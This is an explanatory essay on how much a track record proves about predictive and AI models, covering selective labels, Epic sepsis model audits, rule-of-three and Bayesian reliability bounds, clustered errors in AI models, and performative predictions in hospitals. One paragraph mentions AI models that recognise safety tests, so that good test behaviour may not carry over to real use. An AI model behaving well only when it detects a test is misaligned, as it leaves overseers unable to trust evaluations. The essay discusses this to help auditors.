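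In other records, the missing outcomes never happened. When a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose a bank's model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 665 of them repay. The bank can report that 95% of its approvals were right. It has no results for the 300 applicants it refused, and the record is the same whether the model refused them wisely or badly:

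| Refused applicants who would have repaid | Right decisions among all 1,000 | Repayment rate in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 300 | 905 (90.5%) | 95% |
| 180 of 300 | 785 (78.5%) | 95% |

The share of right decisions could be anywhere from 66.5%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 96.5%, if none would have.

The bank can even improve its record by making more wrong refusals. Suppose it becomes stricter and approves only the 400 applicants with the best scores, of whom 392 repay. Its repayment rate rises from 95% to 98%. It avoids 27 defaults but also turns away 273 people who would have repaid. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the bank loses on a default and earns on a repaid loan, and the repayment rate measures neither.

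One remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If the bank lends to 50 of the 300 and 30 repay, it can estimate that about 180 of the 300 would have repaid, though a sample of 50 gives only a rough figure. The bank bears the losses on the 20 loans that default. Loans that officers approve as exceptions can't replace the random sample, because officers tend to pick people with something in their favor that isn't in the model's data, such as a new job. Those people probably repay more often than the other refused applicants. If the bank skips the random sample and retrains the model only on the loans it made, the next version may repeat the mistaken refusals.

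Diagnostic testing has a similar problem called verification bias. Doctors often confirm a positive test with a more invasive one, such as a biopsy, but seldom do so after a negative result. Further testing could still show whether a patient who tested negative has the disease, whereas a refused applicant has no loan repayment to check.

The hospital example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose staff review all 2,000 patients with an alert, including the 800 who would deteriorate, and again find 20 misses among a random 800 of the 8,000 without one. If they count only the patients they reviewed, the model appears to have caught 800 of 820, a sensitivity of 98%. But they reviewed only one in ten of the patients without an alert, so the 20 misses represent about 200, and the true sensitivity is 80%. The same count understates specificity, giving 39% instead of 87%, because only 780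 of the 1,980 reviewed patients who would not have deteriorated had no alert. Multiplying the results for patients without an alert by ten corrects both figures, provided staff chose those patients at random. If they had chosen the patients who looked worst, multiplying by ten would exaggerate the number of misses.

Wong and colleagues' study cannot be corrected this way, because their definition of sepsis requires both a culture and antibiotics. If a septic patient received neither and the model gave no alert, the case counts as a correct non-alert. The researchers acknowledge that they could not include untreated cases. To estimate how many there were, doctors would have to review a random sample of charts from patients not treated for sepsis.

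### Which version earned the record

The findings about the original Epic model don't automatically apply to the current one. The 2018 version was a fairly simple statistical formula. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. Epic also switched to the Sepsis-3 definition, as it told Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

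Wong and colleagues found that the new version outperformed the old one on the same patients at their four sites, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. When they scored only predictions made before clinicians began to act, the new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90, so the coin-toss result no longer applies to it. But most of its alerts are still wrong. At the threshold that caught 60% of the septic patients included in the analysis, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

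Dutta and colleagues' data are a little less reassuring about leakage in the new version. The researchers list medications and procedures among its inputs. Excluding predictions made after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference to the AUC. Excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75 under Sepsis-3, although another measure, which gives more weight to how many alerts are right, improved. The same kind of cutoff lowered the AUC by at most 0.02 at Wong and colleagues' sites. A hospital would do well to repeat the check on its own patients.

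The older findings still matter to many hospitals. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version as of August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a meta-analysis found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, includes both Michigan studies, which tested the original version. Its average is therefore useful to a hospital that still runs the original, but is weak evidence of how well the new one performs.

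A long record can hide the effect of a recent update. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a month and makes errors in 5% of them for 33 months, and then an update doubles its error rate. Three months later, the error rate over all three years is only 5.4%. An auditor should split the record at every update and treat the results since the latest one as the current version's record. A changed threshold or local tuning also counts as an update, so two hospitals with "version 2" may be running different models. According to Fosset and colleagues, the SPIRIT-AI guidelines already require trial plans to specify the model's version and how its developers will update it.

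Hospitals can reduce the problem by running two versions of a model side by side. At Wong and colleagues' sites, the old model kept calculating scores in the background after the new one took over the alerts, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently before the switch, which lets a hospital see the new version's errors before anyone acts on them.

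### Under what conditions

Even a single version can perform differently in different places. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The second version shows a similar pattern. Wong and colleagues found the two lowest AUCs at specialist referral centers, where patients tended to develop sepsis later in their stay. To catch 60% of septic patients, one site needed a threshold score of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more septic patients than it would expect from the other hospital's record.

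Most studies give each patient a single score, usually the highest before sepsis began, but a nurse has to judge each alert as it comes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring each patient once with scoring every prediction, using the second version of the model without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalizations. For septic patients, the single-score method took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which discarded any false alarms earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis typically went home within five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. The single-score method gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one.

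The researchers then tested how well the model predicted, at every hour of each stay, whether sepsis would follow within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated the common hospital practice of muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell further to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts. Lack of local tuning may explain some of these poor results, since Dutta and colleagues' locally trained version had an AUC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour window.

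Some recent AI models can recognise a test, so their good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. The Epic model doesn't raise this concern, because it calculates its scores the same way whether it is running silently or on a live ward. But suppose another model behaves well in all 1,000 of its safety tests and recognises 900 of them as tests. Only the other 100 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the testers may not know which 100 they are. An auditor should ask how closely the tests resembled real work, and compare the results with logs of what the model did in ordinary use.

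## Calculating how much a record of success proves

Once an auditor knows what a record measured, they can use a few calculations to find how strong a claim it supports. The simplest case is a perfect record, in which somebody checked every output and found no failures, but even this supports weaker claims than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases and the cases are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. An auditor can ask how large p could be before a clean run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the cutoff is the p that solves

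(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a claim that it fails at most once in 100 cases therefore requires about 300 cases without a failure, and a claim of at most once in 10,000 requires about 30,000. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so the second claim requires about 46,000.

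The rarer failures have to be, the longer the record needed to show that they are. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) puts the fatality rate of average US drivers at about one per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a fatality.

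Small samples prove little. If nurses in the hospital example recheck 80 patients without an alert and find no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is still about 3.7%, well above the true 2.5%.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the 1-in-10,000 claim would then need about 47,000 cases.

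### The chance that a clean run continues

People usually want to know how likely the system is to keep working. Answering that takes a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before anyone looks at the record. One way to represent ignorance is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean cases, the chance that the next m are also clean is the average of (1 − p)^(n+m) over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)^n:

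(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this probability is barely more than one half. A system that has handled 1,000 cases without an error has a 91% chance of handling another 100 without one, about an even chance for another 1,000, and a 9% chance for another 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same even odds for software that runs continuously. They considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical airliner systems. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An observer who started with no other evidence would need to see the system run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of running for another billion.

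Other evidence helps less than one might hope. If a developer's methods have succeeded on all n previous products, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that they succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five products. Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

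Some software is very reliable, and long use of many copies can demonstrate this. The Bell system's telephone switches in the US reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But copies of the same software share its faults, so running a thousand copies for a year provides less independent evidence than the combined thousand years of operation would suggest.

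What testing can show about a system's reliability depends on the system, the evidence available, and how confident people need to be. The 1993 paper is often cited as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had set no such limit and that it would be absurd to apply one to every system. Some requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail at most once in a billion demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion tests without a failure.

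Engineers do use clean records to support more modest claims. The international safety standard IEC 61508 describes a statistical method for qualifying existing software based on its failure-free use, though *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that this part of the standard is guidance, not a requirement.

### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

A uniform prior is an odd belief about a system that anyone would consider using, since it makes a failure rate above 50% as likely as one below. Any other complete prior is also hard to justify, because the assessor must assign a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports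 the result that is worst for the system.

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that a system fails at most once in 100,000 cases, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. The worst one puts the probability in two places:

- The 75% goes on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000. This is the highest rate the belief allows, so it gives a good system the smallest chance of producing a clean run.
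- The other 25% goes on a rate just above 1 in 10,000. Such a system only just misses the target, so it has a better chance of a clean run than any worse system.

After n clean cases, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

0.75 × 0.99999^n / (0.75 × 0.99999^n + 0.25 × 0.9999^n)

If n is 30,000, the good system has a 74% chance of a clean run and the bad one has a 5% chance. A clean run therefore raises the assessor's confidence that the system is good from 75% to about 98%.

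Cautious assumptions about the failure rate can require much more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many cases it takes to be 99% sure that the next 46 will be handled without a failure. With a uniform prior, it takes 4,602 cases without a failure. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst within each range. With one choice of ranges, the number rose to 46,861. When the record included one failure, the totals were 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst-case assumptions.

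A developer who fixes the cause of a failure may want to leave that failure out of the record and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in and assume the fix changed nothing. Because the fix may have introduced a new fault, a careful auditor can also do the calculation using only the results since the fix, then use the worse of the two answers.

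### How more clean cases can lower confidence

The calculations so far have assumed that cases are independent, but often they aren't. The Epic sepsis model recalculates each patient's score every 20 minutes, so 30,000 error-free scores might come from only 1,000 patients. If all of a patient's scores are right or wrong together, the auditor has only 1,000 independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

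Salako and Zhao's method lets an assessor doubt that test outcomes are independent without rejecting the assumption. The assessor assigns a small probability to positive correlation, in which successes tend to follow successes and failures tend to follow failures. In the worst case, the system misses the target and its outcomes are perfectly correlated, so it passes every test or fails every test. If such a system has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. In practice, a system could pass every test because all the cases were easy, or because whoever scored the answers couldn't recognise a failure.

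The table applies their formula to the same assessor, first with no doubt about independence and then with a 1% belief in positive correlation.

| Clean cases | Confidence with no doubt | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| 30,000 | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

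With a little doubt about whether the test can detect failures, confidence in the system peaks at around 55,000 clean cases and then falls. A system that fails once in 100,000 cases should have failed about five times in 500,000, and its chance of no failures at all is below 1%. A test that can't detect failures would easily produce the same clean record, so half a million cases without a failure is a reason to question the test. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), using a 5% belief in positive correlation and several priors.

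A very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion drawn from them. In one example from Salako and Zhao, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the system's failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the bound is 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher.

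The method puts all of the doubt on the most extreme kind of correlation. Salako and Zhao defend this caution by arguing that an assessor who can't rule out such correlation has to take it seriously, and should look for evidence that does rule it out. The result also depends on assuming that the system has some faults. If the 75% belief were that it had none, confidence with 1% doubt would level off at nearly 99% instead of falling. It could be realistic to expect no faults in a simple reactor shutdown system, but Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect this of self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning.

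A few failures can make a track record more informative. If some tests fail and most succeed, the outcomes can't be perfectly correlated, and the scoring must be able to detect at least some failures. Confidence can then approach certainty as clean cases accumulate, although it takes many more of them. A hospital can check whether its reviewers recognise failures, without waiting for a real one, by giving them old charts with known misses and seeing how many they find.

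### Failures that an average hides

Suppose a model handles 2,000 cases a month with 95% accuracy, and its accuracy falls to 60% for a group that makes up 1% of cases, such as patients taking a rare drug. Its overall accuracy becomes

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 60% = 94.65%

This is a drop of 0.35 percentage points. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in a month's accuracy, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or 0.49 points. The drop is smaller than that, so nobody could tell it from an ordinary bad month. The model would make about 107 errors a month instead of 100, and chance alone commonly moves the count by ten. The drop would reach two standard errors only after nearly eight months of cases.

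The failure is obvious to anyone who looks at the group separately. Its 20 cases a month would have about eight errors instead of one, and the chance of eight or more at the old accuracy is about three in a million. The difficulty is knowing which group to look at. An auditor who checks 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level could flag about five by chance. A much stricter cutoff would avoid most of these false alarms and still catch a jump from one error to eight.

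A perfect overall record can also prove little about a small group. If 30,000 cases without an error include only 300 from that group, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 10,000 overall but 1 in 100 for the group.

### Being right once and being right every time

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or recur on the same questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 AI models with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions formed 136 families of four close variants. They asked each question six times, then calculated how often a model would answer every variant in a family correctly on all of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers.

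The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. The table compares Kelly and colleagues' results for four models with the results expected if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
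| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |

The measured figures are much higher because a model's errors cluster on particular questions. This clustering is good for most users, but someone who needs one of those questions answered may get a wrong answer every time. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, where asking again would not have helped. The rest came from questions that it got right only some of the time.

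Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models answered that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but gave 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined. A company that used one of these models to check another would often have missed the error.

These error rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since getting 16 answers right is harder than getting one right. But small differences in single-try accuracy can become large when a model must be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16, partly because it refused to answer some questions. An office choosing a model to read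 thousands of similar forms should therefore ask how often the model gets a whole batch right.

### When past cases do resemble future ones

Predicting performance with any of these calculations assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose a model with 30,000 clean cases starts to receive a new kind of patient, who makes up 10% of cases and on whom it fails 5% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times the upper bound calculated from its record. A record of three million clean cases would have given no better warning. Tests for changed cases and charts of error rates can help people notice such a change, but the old record still doesn't apply to the new patients.

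Where the assumption holds, though, a record is often the best evidence available. People can use it without understanding how the system works, which is a big advantage with AI models that even their developers can't fully explain. A record can also reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. A mathematical proof that software is correct applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that this description may not match the real world.

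Many decisions also require only a modest claim about reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Doubts about independence usually matter less for such claims. After 10,000 clean cases, the 1% doubt in the earlier example lowered confidence by less than one percentage point. Independence is also more plausible for a fixed model that scores each case separately than for a system that carries its mistakes from one case to the next.

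People can also make a record representative by checking a random sample of the cases the system is handling now. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort its mail, and a misdirected letter is delayed by a day. If a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen letters from this month and the model sorted all of them correctly, the insurer can be reasonably confident that the model misdirected no more than about 1% of the month's mail. The clerk can repeat the check next month, when the letters may be different.

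## Predictions that change the outcome they are scored on

A hospital that acts on a warning will find it harder to check whether the warning was correct, because successful treatment makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. The insurer's clerk doesn't have this problem when checking last month's letters, because sorting a letter doesn't change where it should have gone.

### From prediction to score

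Performativity occurs when someone acts on a model's prediction, the action changes the outcome, and the institution scores the prediction against the changed outcome.

Let x be a patient's data, ŷ the model's prediction, and p(x, ŷ) the chance that the patient deteriorates once staff have seen that prediction. The prediction is performative if changing ŷ while x stays the same would change p(x, ŷ). Ordinary scoring assumes that p(x, ŷ) depends only on x. A model usually gives the same ŷ to every patient with the same x, so its log contains no patients with the same data but different predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that such a log is not enough, in general, to work out how much of the outcome came from the patient's condition and how much from the prediction.

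The effect disappears if any step in the chain is missing. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) point out that someone must find the prediction credible enough to use, and that either the outcome or its measurement must change as a result. They illustrate a change in measurement with software that predicts where crime will occur. Police send more patrols to the predicted area, the patrols notice more crime, and the recorded crime rate rises even if people there behave as before.

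The simplest case to analyse is a hospital that deploys a model once and never retrains it, because retraining on the altered outcomes adds further problems.

### A warning model that seems to get worse

In the hospital example, the model alerts staff to 2,000 patients, 800 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Suppose staff treat these patients and prevent half of the deteriorations. The alerts are as good as before, but the positive predictive value calculated from the log falls from 40% to 20%. Sensitivity also falls, because the log contains only 600 deteriorations and the model gave an alert for 400 of them.

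A much worse model could produce the same 20%, for example if it identified only 400 of the 1,000 patients who would deteriorate and treatment had no effect on them.

| | Good model, nobody treated | Good model, treatment prevents half | Worse model, treatment prevents none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among 2,000 patients with an alert | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Deteriorations among 8,000 patients without one | 200 | 200 | 600 |
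| Observed positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Observed sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 40% |
| Observed negative predictive value | 97.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

A hospital that follows up only its alerts can't tell the last two columns apart. If it switches off the good model because four in five alerts seem wrong, 400 more patients will deteriorate. The hospital can distinguish the two models by also counting deteriorations among patients without alerts, because the good model missed 200 patients and the worse one missed 600.

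This comparison works because treatment after an alert doesn't affect patients who never had one. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proves that negative predictive value stays correct as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. That condition fails if nurses skip their usual extra look at patients because there was no alert. Some of those patients will deteriorate as a result, and the model's misses might rise from 200 to 300 without any change in its scores.

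The comparison also assumes that about 1,000 patients would still deteriorate untreated. Suppose instead that the number had fallen to 600 and treatment prevented nothing. A model that caught 400 of the 600 would produce the same log as in the middle column. As Ansari and colleagues point out, nobody can test directly whether the underlying rate has stayed the same, because nobody sees what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. To recover the true figures, the hospital needs other evidence, such as the known effect of the treatment or a hold-out group.

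How often staff act on the alerts is useful evidence, and *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring it. If staff treated only 200 of the 2,000 patients with alerts, treatment could have prevented at most 200 deteriorations, so treatment alone couldn't explain a drop from 800 to 400.

The distortion can be large even when a model changes the care of fairly few patients. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, while the model's true accuracy stayed the same. Its observed positive predictive value was then about 65% below the true value, and its observed sensitivity was about 40% below.

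A prediction of safety can defeat itself by leading people to withdraw the care that kept patients safe, so a self-defeating prediction isn't always a sign of success. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case. A model built to find pneumonia patients at low enough risk to treat at home predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma. Earlier asthma patients had probably done well because hospitals gave them intensive care. If doctors had relied on the prediction and sent new asthma patients home, more of them would probably have died than the model predicted.

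### A survival model that seems to get better

Suppose another hospital has 2,000 patients with a serious illness, 1,000 in each of two groups, and has always treated everyone with the illness. With treatment, 50% of group A and 80% of group B survive. A model learns these rates from the hospital's records and predicts them correctly. When the treatment becomes scarce, the hospital withholds it from anyone whose predicted survival is below 60%, which is everyone in group A. Without treatment, 20% of group A survive.

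| | Survivors in group A | Survivors in group B | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 500 | 800 | 700 | 0.66 |
| Only group B treated | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 0.80 |

The new policy causes 300 extra deaths, yet the model's AUC rises by about 0.14. When a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. Before the change, 800 of 1,300 survivors were in group B (62%) and 500 of 700 deaths were in group A (71%), which averages to 0.66. Afterwards, 800 of 1,000 survivors are in group B and 800 of 1,000 deaths are in group A, so the AUC is 0.80. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because withholding treatment has widened the difference in survival rates between the groups.

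Nothing in this record prompts anyone to look for a mistake. A doctor who took a score below 60% to mean the patient would die used to be right half the time and is now right 80% of the time. If the treatment never kills anyone, 500 of the 800 patients who died in group A would have died even with treatment, but nobody can tell which 500. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that predictions of this kind prevent learning even when they don't change the outcome. The 500 deaths are an example, because doctors never find out whether treatment would have failed those patients.

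Doctors do sometimes ration treatment this way. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, mention scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment. They also describe a hypothetical cancer center that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest. A model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, so the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, so these patients lose a treatment that helped them. The center keeps giving it to patients with slow-growing tumors, who didn't benefit.

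The best evidence on real patients concerns doctors' own predictions. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 people who were comatose after doctors restarted their hearts, 1,431 of whom died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Expert reviewers believed that 913 of the 1,431 (64%) would have had some chance of recovery if life support had continued. Fewer than 913 might have recovered, since a chance may be small and the reviewers were also guessing, but these deaths are still poor evidence that the original predictions were right. To avoid this problem, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) studied patients who stayed on life support.

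### When a rising AUC means harm

van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out exactly when a model can harm patients while its AUC holds steady or rises. They consider a treatment that patients either get or don't get, an outcome that either happens or doesn't, and a model that uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumor is growing fast. Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Before the model arrived, doctors treated everyone or treated no one.
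- Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

Under these assumptions, the paper proves that a substantial set of models will harm patients and still have an AUC at least as high as before. Accuracy on past data makes no difference, so a model with an excellent record in validation studies can do this as easily as one with a poor record.

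The proof depends on the fact that only one group's treatment changes. If doctors used to treat everyone, the group with the lower score loses treatment. If they used to treat no one, the group with the higher score gains it. The AUC rises if the change moves the two groups' outcomes further apart and falls if it brings them closer together. Someone who knows the old policy, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, can therefore infer from the AUC whether patients gained or lost:

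| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The survival model belongs in the first row, and the warning model belongs in the last if nobody received early treatment before it was introduced. The warning model's AUC, calculated only from whether it gave an alert, falls from 0.83 to 0.75 because 400 deteriorations were prevented.

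Ordinary treatments can lead to this kind of harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated results for a range of plausible treatment effects and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. In some of these cases, the treatment helped patients on average, which is normally a condition for approval. They also note that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which would miss the problem.

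They intend the table for working out afterwards whether a hospital may have harmed patients by deploying a model without a proper test. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

### What calibration can reveal

Calibration is more informative than AUC here. The survival model predicts a 50% chance of survival for every patient in group A, but only 20% survive once the hospital acts on the predictions. A hospital that compared predictions with outcomes would notice the gap.

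Van Amsterdam and colleagues' second theorem concerns a model that was calibrated on past data and that doctors then use to treat one group but not the other. The model will still be calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment policy didn't change or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. In the example, the prediction of 50% could stay correct only if group A survived equally well without treatment. So if such a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts.

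The paper's conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes a little too far. If a hospital uses a model to stop giving patients an ineffective treatment, survival stays the same and the model stays calibrated, but the patients avoid the side effects and the hospital saves money.

When calibration does change, the gap shows whether outcomes were better or worse than predicted, which a change in AUC does not. In group A, survival is 30 percentage points below the prediction, exactly the amount it fell when the patients lost the treatment. Among the warning model's alerts, the average predicted risk is 40% and the observed rate is 20%, so treatment prevented half the deteriorations. But the hospital can interpret the gaps this way only if nothing else has changed. Survival would also fall below the prediction if the hospital began admitting sicker patients.

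A model can be calibrated after deployment and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the hospital treats anyone with a predicted survival of at least 40%, and group A has 1,000 people. If the model gives them a 50% chance, doctors treat them and 50% survive. If it gives them a 20% chance, doctors withhold treatment and 20% survive. Both predictions are accurate, but 300 more people die under the second.

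This is a small example of an old problem in social science. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was futile because forecasts influence events. Later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is possible no matter how predictions affect events, but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

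Good calibration before deployment also does not show whether a treatment works. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a prediction combines the treatment's effect with the amount of treatment past patients received. A predicted improvement of one point could mean that past patients received an average of one dose worth one point, or two doses worth half a point each. In the example, a decision-maker who rightly expects the treatment to help sees a perfectly calibrated prediction, wrongly concludes that the treatment does little, and withholds it. The same decision-maker makes the right choice after also learning how much treatment past patients received.

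### More than two groups, and mixed treatment in the past

Real models use many features, and real doctors seldom treat everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work. Simple examples show that much of the calibration result still holds in these cases, but the table for interpreting AUC does not.

Suppose the hospital has three groups and used to treat all of them. It now withholds treatment from anyone with predicted survival below 60%:

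| | Patients | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment | Treated now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | No |
| Group 2 | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | No |
| Group 3 | 200 | 80% | Unknown | Yes |

The treatment never helped group 1, but 300 more patients in group 2 die. This time the AUC falls, from 0.71 to 0.63, because the model still ranks group 2 above group 1 although both groups now survive at the same rate. According to the table for two groups, this fall would mean that patients had benefited. Calibration still reveals the harm, since 20% of group 2 survive instead of the predicted 50%.

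The past policy matters too. Suppose the treatment was always scarce, so the hospital had enough for 1,000 of its 2,000 patients and used to allocate it by lottery. Half of each group received it. In group A, survival is again 50% with treatment and 20% without, so 35% survived overall. The hospital now gives all the treatment to group B, where 80% survive with it. Whether this saves lives depends on how well group B did without treatment:

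| Group B's survival without treatment | AUC before | AUC after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1,025 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 900 | 1,000 |

The AUC rises in every row, but the new policy saves 25 lives in the first, makes no difference in the second and causes 100 more deaths in the third. A hospital can't ration a treatment well using predicted survival alone, because it needs to know how much the treatment improves each patient's chances.

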